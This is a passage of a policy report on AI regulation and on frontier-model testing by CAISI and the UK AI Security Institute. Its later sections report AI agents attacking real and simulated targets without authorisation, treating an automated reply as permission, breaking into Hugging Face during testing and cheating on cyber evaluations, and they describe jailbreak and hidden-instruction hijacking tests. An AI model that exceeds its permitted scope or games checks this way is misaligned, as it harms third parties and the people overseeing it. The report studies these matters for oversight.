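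In May 2026, Legisletter's *S. 2750* listed no action on the bill after its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Cruz introduced it. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### The arguments over the bill

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, supports the idea with reservations. It first argues that regulation lags behind technology, so old rules block products that rule-makers never imagined. Cato concedes that this has hardly hindered consumer AI and applies the argument to health care, transport and finance. Transport rules written for human drivers are a convincing example. The duty to explain a refused loan is a weaker one, because a borrower needs the explanation just as much when a machine makes the decision.

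Cato also argues that sandboxes bring in new firms and improve the rules. It cites a 2020 World Bank survey in which 88% of regulators with sandboxes said they had attracted innovators, and half said they had revised regulations using what they learned. These are regulators' judgements of their own programmes, and revising a rule does not always improve it. Cato also wants a scheme ready for emergencies, when the government may need to relax a rule quickly, as American regulators did to authorise COVID-19 vaccines. That is a good reason for a power to waive rules in a crisis, but not for ten-year waivers in ordinary times.

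Cato has serious reservations about the SANDBOX Act because it provides no money for the extra work, puts few limits on waiver powers, and could let a president favour chosen companies for a decade. Cato suggests tighter limits on scope and duration, and a way to veto individual decisions.

The Center for American Progress, in *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* (2026), argues that the bill would allow broad deregulation under the guise of promoting innovation. Earlier critics made several claims that would support this conclusion.

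Critics object first to the bill's reach. In a letter published by the Writers Guild of America, a coalition warns that civil-rights and environmental protections could be among the rules at risk. IAPP's *US senator aims to advance US AI leadership* quotes Cruz's reply that a sandbox "is not a free pass", and that conduct that is illegal without AI will stay illegal with it. He is right that consumer-protection, negligence and copyright law would still apply. But a waiver permits something that a regulation forbids, so his reply does not hold for the waived rule itself.

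The 90-day deadline supports the critics' second premise, that the procedure favours approval. UNSGSA and CCAF found that regulators often underestimate the work a sandbox involves, and under this bill an agency that missed the deadline would grant waivers it had not examined. A deadline protects companies from endless delay, but the bill could do that by requiring a reasoned answer.

The coalition also considers ten years far longer than any pilot needs. Some harms take years to appear, which is a reason to follow customers for longer, but a company need not keep its exemption throughout that time. Goodwin argues in *The Rise of OIRA 2.0* that exemptions for individual businesses invite political favours and would come with little transparency. In *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, the Senate Commerce Committee points to regular reports to Congress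 on how often agencies waive or modify rules. But a count of waivers would not show why one company got relief and its competitor did not.

Cato and the bill's opponents both worry about the length of the waivers, the weak limits and the risk of favouritism, and Cato thinks Congress can fix these problems. Requiring the agency's consent, as Utah does, would remove the worst procedural problems.

### Britain's AI Growth Lab

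The British government announced a similar plan, the AI Growth Lab, on 21 October 2025. The lab would temporarily suspend or adjust individual regulations so that companies could test AI products in real conditions (Deniston and Bickerstaff, 2025, *The UK government has announced plans to introduce regulatory sandboxes*). Officials would stop a test if an unacceptable risk emerged. The government named health care, transport and advanced manufacturing as likely fields. It asked for views on whether to run one central lab or let the lead regulator in each sector run its own.

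The government ruled out relaxing consumer protection, safety provisions, fundamental rights, workers' protections and intellectual property rights, but it did not list the rules it would relax. The safety exclusion could leave little to test, because many of the rules that hold back AI in hospitals and vehicles, such as a requirement for a human driver, exist for safety. The government may mean that a trial must be as safe as it would be under the rule, even if the company achieves this by other means. That would be workable, but someone would have to judge whether the substitute was good enough.

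Britain's AI Growth Lab was still a proposal in mid-September 2026, almost 11 months after the call for evidence, according to Solicitors Journal's *Call for evidence on AI regulation*.

### Do waivers show which rules are unnecessary?

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, compares the SANDBOX Act's waivers to clinical trials. Just as a drug trial shows which medicines work, a waiver would show which rules protect consumers and which only get in the way. Utah's office likewise hopes its pilots will show whether a rule needs updating.

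A drug trial compares patients who receive the drug with similar patients who do not. The equivalent for a rule would be:

protection from the rule = rate of harm without it − rate of harm with it

A waiver normally provides only the first of these rates, and that rate is imperfect because the company must adopt other safeguards. During Doctronic's first phase, a licensed doctor approves every renewal, which is what the suspended rule was meant to ensure. The results can therefore show how well the AI predicts doctors' decisions, but not whether patients are safe without a doctor, which the second phase would begin to test. Even then, a good result would show only that the trial's safeguards can replace the rule, and the legislature would have to write those safeguards into the law.

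The trial would also have to measure what happens to patients, because a doctor and an AI system can agree on a renewal and both be wrong. The medical board was concerned that people would stay on unsuitable treatment, so researchers would need to count side effects, hospital admissions and missed changes of dose, probably for longer than a year. They would also need to count benefits, such as patients who kept taking a medicine they would otherwise have run out of.

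Those patients need a fair comparison group. Utah's office admits that it cannot yet describe the system's safety with confidence, partly because nobody knows how patients who choose the system differ from those who don't. The office could address this by randomly sending half of eligible requests straight to the pharmacy and the other half to a doctor first.

Detecting an increase in a rare harm requires a large trial. Suppose that one prescription renewal in 1,000 causes serious harm when a doctor approves it, and two in 1,000 when the AI does. A trial would need about 23,500 renewals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Doctronic's original plan covered 1,250 patients in its first two phases, and a trial of that size could easily miss a doubling of serious harm.

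Good conduct by companies in a sandbox is also weak evidence of how less careful competitors would act if the legislature repealed the rule for everyone. Companies in a sandbox have volunteered and passed a review, and they know that officials can end their trials at any time.

Waivers provide the best evidence when a rule prescribes a method and officials can quickly check whether another method achieves the same purpose. Malaysia's trial of remote identity checks fit this description because the central bank could find out whether customers were who they claimed to be. The effect of waiving a lender's duty to explain a refused loan is much harder to test. Complaints might fall only because borrowers no longer learned that the lender had used the wrong income figure. Researchers would have to find the rejected applicants, check the data behind each refusal, and work out how many could have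 had the decision corrected if the lender had explained it.

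## Pre-release testing of frontier models in the United States

No federal law requires developers of frontier models to submit them for testing before release. Unlike companies that ask Utah for relief from a rule, these developers do not need an exemption from a testing requirement, so federal testers have depended on voluntary agreements with them since 2024.

The testers work at a small centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded the centre as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and its name changed again in autumn 2026. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes that Congress has not formally authorised the centre, which makes it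 easier for an administration to rename or reorganise it.

### From two developers to five

The first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include all frontier developers.

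The centre narrowed the second of these gaps on 5 May 2026, when it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic continue under updated memoranda. The new agreements brought the number of developers to five. The announcement did not mention Meta.

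Axios saw the new agreements as a sharp change for an administration that had prioritized rapid innovation. A day earlier, news outlets had reported that the White House was considering closer oversight of AI models, possibly including government clearance before release.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that Lutnick had made CAISI industry's primary point of contact in the US government for testing, joint research and best practices in commercial AI, a role much like that of an innovation office. Unlike the FCA, CAISI has no rules of its own to interpret for firms, but it can explain how the government tests for a dangerous capability and put a developer in touch with other agencies. A developer also risks less by being frank with CAISI than with the FCA because CAISI cannot fine it, although other agencies that join the tests may have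 powers of their own.

### What the agreements provide

CAISI can test a model before its public release, when the developer can still retrain it, strengthen its filters or delay the launch. It can also test the model after release. Later tests are useful because people keep developing better tools and prompts, which may reveal abilities that earlier tests missed.

Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. Suppose that testers ask a model 50 questions about making a dangerous pathogen and it refuses 48 of them. The testers still know almost nothing about the model's knowledge of the subject. If a version without safeguards then answers 40 of the 50 correctly, they know that the model has the ability and that only the refusals keep it from users. They can then test how hard it is to get past the refusals in the ordinary version.

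The agreements also support testing in classified settings. An expert testing whether a model could help attack a military network may need to check its answers against secret information, or ask questions that are themselves classified. But people without a security clearance, perhaps including many of the developer's own engineers, cannot see the detailed findings.

Evaluators from other agencies may take part. They also give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

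By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. The total includes evaluations done after release and may count several of the same model, so it doesn't show how many models the centre tested before release. Nor does it show how often developers changed a model because of the results. NIST says the agreements drive "voluntary product improvements", and its announcement mentions no power to delay a release.

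### A published evaluation: DeepSeek

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It compared them with three OpenAI models and one from Anthropic on 19 sets of tests, which covered skills such as programming and cybersecurity as well as resistance to misuse.

In one test of safeguards, the evaluators made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, which is wording meant to get past a model's refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Another test measured vulnerability to hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to follow the hidden instructions than agents built on the American models.

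The gap between 94% and 8% is too wide to be explained by a few badly chosen requests. But both rates are for one well-known jailbreak, which American developers had probably trained their models to resist, and a determined attacker would try others. Even at an 8% rate, an attacker who can keep trying is likely to succeed. If each request had an independent 8% chance of success, 20 requests would produce at least one harmful answer about 81% of the time (1 − 0.92²⁰).

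The evaluation is a good example of the centre's methods, but it is weak evidence of how the centre treats companies that cooperate with it, because DeepSeek's models were already public and CAISI did not depend on the company for access. A harsh report on an unreleased American model would be more awkward, because the developer could respond by sharing less next time. NIST also expects the agreements to inform the government about international AI competition. This gives the centre a reason to compare American models with Chinese ones, and may tempt officials to emphasise results that favour the American models.

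### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump planned to sign an order on AI security on 21 May 2026 but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. He privately signed a scaled-back version on 2 June, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note from the lobbying firm BGR. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the full text of the order, Executive Order 14409.

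The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design a voluntary scheme. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, while CISA helps to defend civilian networks. The three had to consult the Commerce Department through NIST, but the order does not name CAISI.

Under the scheme, the agencies develop classified tests of a model's advanced cyber capabilities and set a threshold. The NSA's director consults other officials and then decides whether a model crosses the threshold, which makes it a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask about a model's status while still building it.

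The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together. The partners get the model early to help them strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power grids.

Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to several banks and power companies on 1 June and to everyone else on 1 July. The government's access could begin as early as 2 May. From 1 June, the banks and power companies would have a month to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before criminals could use the same model to look for them. The order sets 30 days as the maximum for the government's early access, so a developer that offered five days would still comply.

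Under section 3(c) of the order, none of this may be read as authorizing a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models. A developer can decline to take part, and one that does take part can still release its model after being told it is dangerous.

The order is narrower than CAISI's agreements because its threshold depends only on cyber capabilities. A model with mediocre hacking ability would not become a covered frontier model, even if it were very good at explaining how to grow a pathogen. CAISI could still examine that model under an agreement with its developer.

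### Objections to the scheme

The Congressional Research Service says reviews could miss dangerous models if major developers refuse to take part, the agencies define covered models too narrowly, or the time is too short to find the risks. It also warns that collecting sensitive details of models and cyber threats in federal systems could make those systems a target. The order provides no new money, so the agencies have to pay for the work from existing funds.

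In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists paper, the policy researcher Mingyan (Iris) Liu objects that the NSA both helps to set the threshold and decides which models cross it, and that no outsider can catch its mistakes. Liu proposes that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres have secure facilities and suitable staff, and their contracts restrict work for other clients, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. They would be less independent of the Defense Department, which sponsors them and includes the NSA. They might therefore be better at catching a technical error than at resisting a decision their sponsor wanted.

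Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. Early access is valuable, since a bank with a month's head start is better protected than its competitors. Without public criteria, a company that the government turns down cannot tell whether its security was too weak or its rivals had better connections. The government has a reason to keep the cyber threshold secret, because publishing it might reveal what officials fear most, but the qualifications for a trusted partner do not seem to need the same secrecy.

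### Pressure behind the voluntary scheme

In June, the government also imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). It asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners. Members of both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls on Anthropic, and a legal technology company sued. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider.

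These events make the order look less voluntary in practice. A developer that has seen the government take a rival's models off the market has a strong reason to offer early access, whatever section 3(c) provides. This pressure may increase participation, but it lacks the safeguards of a law, such as a published threshold, a deadline for the government and a duty to give reasons. Developers cannot know in advance which results would lead to a ban, and the public cannot tell whether officials treat companies alike.

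### The unpublished framework of August 2026

A White House official quoted in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) said the agencies had finished the framework for the voluntary tests by their deadline at the start of August. The framework covers cybersecurity tests of frontier models before their wider release. The White House was already discussing the next steps.

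On 10 September, CBS News reported that the White House had still not published the framework. Liu's 9 October critique also treats the definition of a covered frontier model as non-public and the criteria for trusted partners as missing.

Because of this secrecy, outsiders cannot tell which developers have agreed to take part, how much access they give, or what happens if a test goes badly. The order required only the tests themselves to be classified, so the government could publish the procedure without revealing any test questions. By comparison, the FCA publishes its criteria and the main terms of its trials but keeps the details of each firm's plan confidential.

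### The centre in late 2026

In April 2026 the government hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, as director of CAISI and reportedly forced him out after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, announced the May agreements but resigned within months. The head of NIST has since served as acting director, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (8 November 2026).

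The centre also stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. By then OpenAI, one of the companies whose models the centre tests, had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

In autumn the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name follows the president's preferred term for AI. *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes how NASA was hurrying to obey an executive order that renames AI "super intelligence" across the government. The centre's work still includes evaluating advanced models.

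A change in who supervises the staff could matter more. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters story based on a report by The Information, says the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads the president's science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, around the time Burns left. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI.

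Two former officials gave the Associated Press a similar account in November, saying that the government had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

### Independence or influence

Critics told the Associated Press that political officials could change or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that this has happened. The new reporting line is more worrying, however, because the centre has stopped publishing reports, so officials could hide an unwelcome result without altering it.

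América TeVé's longer version of the Associated Press story quotes Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute. Toh sees a wider shift towards treating AI model safety as a matter of national security, with the secrecy and executive discretion this involves. He fears that risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights will receive less attention. The June order supports his point, since its tests cover cyber capabilities and would not detect a model that discriminated against job applicants.

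Others argue that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. It has little of either, and its budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It also cannot stop a release, so its findings matter only if someone with power acts on them. A warning sent directly to Kratsios and Cairncross is more likely to change a decision than one passed up through NIST and the Commerce Department.

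Closeness to the White House helps the centre warn the government quickly, but it makes it harder for the public to trust the centre's judgement, especially of a company that the president favours or dislikes. The government could reduce this conflict by requiring the centre to publish a summary of every evaluation within a fixed time after the model's release. The summary would give the method and main results but omit details that would help an attacker. Officials could still receive early warnings, but would find it harder to hide a bad result.

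The centre's purpose is also becoming less clear. In September President Trump asked AI companies to regulate themselves under a voluntary pact, but his administration has not explained how it will supervise them. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have promoted outside evaluators, whose access the companies can limit and whose advice they can ignore. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil-rights group, asked what role government testing would have if companies also set up their own evaluations and hired their own evaluators. One possible answer is that the government, unlike an evaluator chosen by a company, can test with classified information and examine every developer in the same way.

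Testing is getting harder. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher joining the University of California, Berkeley, says there is still no standard way to test how safely AI agents act in the real world. Older methods check only the final result, so an agent that books the right flight passes even if it made a serious error along the way, such as sending the customer's passport details to a stranger. To catch such errors, evaluators have to examine every step the agent took, and there may be thousands of them.

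Two draft bills in the House of Representatives would give the centre a firmer legal basis, making it harder for one administration to close or redirect it. The Great American AI Act, which Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released for comment in June, would establish the centre by law and task it with evaluating AI systems and developing voluntary standards. A draft from the House Science Committee (2026) would create a process for voluntary agreements under which the centre could run classified and unclassified evaluations, but a developer could still refuse to let the centre test its model.

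### How the American AI Security Act would work

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, objected to the voluntary approach on the day the president signed the order. In *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), he called the order a step in the right direction that "lacks real teeth". He announced the American AI Security Act on 18 September and introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York.

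According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, the Commerce Department would first write regulations for the models the bill covers, in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. The developer of a covered model would then have to give the NSA access to it before its first release, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The developer would have to do the same before deploying a substantially modified version.

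The NSA would have 30 days to find out whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It could extend the review once, by another 30 days, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. It could then make recommendations, which the developer would generally have to carry out before deployment. If the government did not finish the review in time, the developer could deploy the model.

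For example, if a developer submitted a model on 1 March, the NSA would have until 31 March to test it, or until 30 April with an extension. If the NSA found that a simple trick made the model write malicious software, it might recommend a stronger filter, which the developer would normally have to install before launch. If the NSA had not finished by 30 April, the developer could launch the model with its existing filter.

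### The order and the bill compared

| | Executive order of June 2026 | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Voluntary | Mandatory for covered models |
| Which models | The NSA's director decides, using a classified threshold | Commerce Department regulations, written with the NSA and others |
| Risks examined | Advanced cyber capabilities | Cyberattacks and chemical, biological or radiological weapons |
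| What the developer provides | Access to the model, with protection for trade secrets | Access to the model, and information about training, safety tests and deployment plans |
| When | Before release to trusted partners | Before first release, and before deployment of a substantially modified version |
| Length of review | Up to 30 days | 30 days, with one possible extension of 30 |
| Effect of a bad result | No duty to change or delay the model | The developer must generally carry out the NSA's recommendations |
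| If the government is late | The developer can release the model | The developer can release the model |

The order and the bill differ most in what happens after a bad test result. Under the order, a developer can release a model the day after the NSA discovers that it can break into a power grid. The bill would require the developer to deal with the problem first, which would create something close to the preclearance that section 3(c) of the order excludes.

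Because developers would have to submit modified versions, they could not leave the NSA's review to change a model quickly, the way Upstart left its arrangement with the CFPB. The effect of this duty would depend largely on how the Commerce Department defined a substantial modification. A definition that was too loose would let a developer make a large change through a series of small updates, while one that was too strict would delay routine repairs by a month, including those that made the model safer.

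The bill partly addresses Liu's criticism, because the Commerce Department would write the regulations on covered models and the NSA would apply them. But the NSA would still have its own conflict of interest, because it breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones and might see an unusually capable hacking model as a useful tool. A mandatory review would also give the agency detailed information about every leading developer's models.

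Gottheimer argues that private testers cannot replace the government because they lack the capacity and the security clearances. The point about clearances is strong for tests that use classified information about weapons but weaker for tests of safeguards, since skilled outsiders can try to get past a filter without such information.

### What a missed deadline would mean

Like the SANDBOX Act, Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would let a company go ahead if the government missed its deadline. A missed deadline would do less harm under Gottheimer's bill because developers can already release their models without government approval, whereas under the SANDBOX Act it would suspend a rule that now protects people.

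Still, the bill would work only if the NSA could finish its reviews on time. If six developers each submitted four covered versions a year, the NSA would have 24 reviews to complete. At 30 days each, about two would be under way at any time, or about four if every review needed the extension. Competing developers often release models within days of each other, so the peaks would be higher than these averages. The NSA would probably finish the easiest reviews on time but not the hardest, which are likely to involve the most capable models.

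Congress could change the default so that a developer had to wait until the review was complete. An understaffed or hostile agency could then block a model by doing nothing. As a compromise, Congress could let the NSA ask a judge for more time if it could show early signs of a serious danger.

A review before release would also come too late to catch harm during development. In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In that case, OpenAI's own security during testing would have mattered more than a government review before launch.

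### A rival proposal and the prospects in Congress

Anthropic has shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. According to the law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), large developers would have to test their models for serious risks, and evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review them regularly. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have to report it within 72 hours.

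The government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable risk that it would soon cause over $1 billion in damage or leave more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to stop the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

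Gottheimer's bill would make the developer wait for a review, while Anthropic's would make the government prove its case in court. The court procedure would better protect developers from arbitrary decisions, such as those based on political favour. It would also protect Anthropic from a repeat of the June export controls, so the company has an obvious interest in it. But the government might struggle to prove a risk of that size before anyone had used the model, particularly if it had to rely on evaluators with less access to secret information than the NSA.

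MeriTalk reports that Gottheimer's bill went to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Intelligence. Like the SANDBOX Act, it will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. The next Congress may be more receptive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and that many voters told pollsters AI had influenced their choice. Trahan was already reworking another frontier AI bill to add stricter reporting and audit requirements.

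Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds bipartisan interest in AI safety rules but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain, because a Republican president will face a Democratic Congress. President Trump, whose order expressly avoided creating a mandatory review, could veto a bill that required one. Supporters would then need a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override the veto.

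## The UK AI Security Institute: testing by a body without regulatory powers

Britain also tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, through the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The government set it up in 2023, the year of the first AI safety summit, and called it the AI Safety Institute until early 2025. It is the best-funded government body of its kind, and it still publishes many of its results, which its American counterpart has stopped doing.

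### How the institute gets access to models

No British law requires a developer to show the institute a model. The institute describes its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations". It also has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind and, since May 2026, a partnership with Microsoft that covers dangerous capabilities and safeguards. A developer that cooperates lets the institute's researchers use a model before release, sometimes with safeguards switched off. The researchers report their findings, and the developer decides how to respond.

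The institute cannot force a developer to share a model, fine the developer for refusing, or delay the launch. By contrast, the FCA can withhold a licence from a firm that will not answer its questions, and the European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market.

Developers still have reasons to cooperate. The institute's researchers may find a weakness that a developer's staff missed, and they work with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on defending computer networks. A developer can also tell customers that a government has examined its model. These benefits may look smaller when a competitor is about to launch.

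The institute can test open-weight models without permission, because anyone can download and run them. In July 2026 the institute and CAISI jointly assessed one such model, Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading American models in cyber capability. But the institute can usually test these models only after release, when the developer can no longer recall downloaded copies.

### The evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview

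In April 2026 the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, the model had to find a weakness in a small target and retrieve a hidden "flag". On expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

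Each of those challenges tests one skill, but a real attack combines many, so the second kind of test used a cyber range, a simulated network built for practising attacks. The range, called "The Last Ones", represents a company's network, and the attack on it takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

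Mythos Preview made ten attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes. It completed all 32 steps in three of them, which no model had done before, and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not complete a second range that simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the result is little evidence of how well it can attack the equipment.

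Both ranges were easier than many real networks because nobody was defending them and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had gained access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

### What ten runs can establish

Three successes in ten attempts prove that the model can complete the range, but they give only a rough estimate of how often it would do so. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. At a rate of 7%, the model would have about a 2.5% chance of succeeding three or more times in ten, and at 65% it would have a similar chance of succeeding three times or fewer.

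Later tests had similarly few runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and the industrial range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten, according to results quoted in Shah's (2026) *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

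| Model and range | Completed attempts | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, "The Last Ones" | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5, "The Last Ones" | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| Newer Mythos Preview, "The Last Ones" | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Newer Mythos Preview, "Cooling Tower" | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

The intervals overlap so much that the counts cannot show whether Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5. Even the rise from three to six between the two versions of Mythos Preview could easily be luck. If the versions were equally good, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided). The newer version's success on "Cooling Tower" makes a real improvement more likely. The average number of completed steps is also useful because it distinguishes an attempt that failed at step 31 from one that failed at step 3.

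A run of failures is harder to interpret. A model that succeeds once in ten attempts has about a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row, and a tester might wrongly conclude that it lacks the ability. The same problem affects tests of safeguards, where the tester hopes to see no harmful answers. The 3/*n* rule puts the upper limit on the true rate of harmful answers at about 3% after 100 runs without one, and lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 such runs.

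More runs on "The Last Ones" would give a better estimate of the model's performance on that range, but they would not show how it performs on a network with a different design. A limited testing budget may therefore be better spent on a few different networks than on hundreds of runs on one.

### The evaluation of GPT-6 Astra

The institute tested GPT-6 Astra to find out whether it would attack targets that nobody had authorised, whereas the Mythos evaluation had measured what a model could do when researchers told it to attack.

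On 28 July 2026 the AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models, and in ten of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest.

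The institute therefore ran the Astra tests entirely in simulation, before the model's public release. Other language models generated everything Astra encountered, so its actions could not affect a real system. The researchers also switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block such attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains the design.

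Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5 (Help Net Security, *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). The institute then rewrote the instructions to make clear that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated outside target.

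Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply saying to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A company that relies on its AI agents to ask before doing something risky should therefore make sure a person answers, or that the default answer is no.

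The institute considers simulation awareness the main limitation of these results. A model that detects it is in a simulation may behave better because it infers that someone is watching, or worse because it infers that nothing is at stake. After reviewing the transcripts, the institute cautiously concluded that Astra could possibly attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

The 29.2% comes from scenarios based on earlier incidents, in which models went too far while taking a cybersecurity test. Most users never give a model such a task, so the figure is also not an estimate of how often Astra would attack someone in everyday use. The comparison with the older models is more informative, because the newest model did worst in the same kind of scenario. Past incidents are a good guide to failures that have already happened, but the institute calls detecting new kinds of failure an urgent and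 unsolved problem.

### Why a short test before launch leaves much unknown

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would work with government agencies to test Astra, and it released the model on 3 September. The institute's report appeared on 28 September. Developers set their own launch dates, so a tester may have only days or weeks with a model before customers start using it.

A thorough test can take a long time to prepare. The institute spent five months building its hardest cyber range, "Zero Energy", which simulates a well-protected company network and was deliberately designed with no route in. The institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, but OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. With only 12 attempts, this result is still consistent with a true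 success rate as low as about 74%.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the older GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, but that a typical run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. A tester with five days could fit in two such runs, one after the other. Running many copies at once would produce more results but would not leave more time to find a fault in the test and start again. "Zero Energy" had such a fault, a configuration error that gave the models a better starting position than the institute had intended. At $429 each, the 3,000 runs needed to show that a failure rate is below 0.1% would cost about $1.3 million.

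The institute published these results on 1 December in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), almost three months after GPT-6 Astra went on the market.

A short test may also underestimate a model because it allows the model too few tokens. Mythos Preview was still making progress on "The Last Ones" when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and the institute expected it to do better with more. An attacker who cares enough about one target can use more tokens than the tester did.

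Researchers also need time to read the results. The institute found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so someone has to check whether the model solved a task or found a way around it. Finally, the developer may keep changing the model until launch. In 2025 the institute examined a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, and results from a snapshot apply to the finished model only if the later changes were small.

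### What a finding changes

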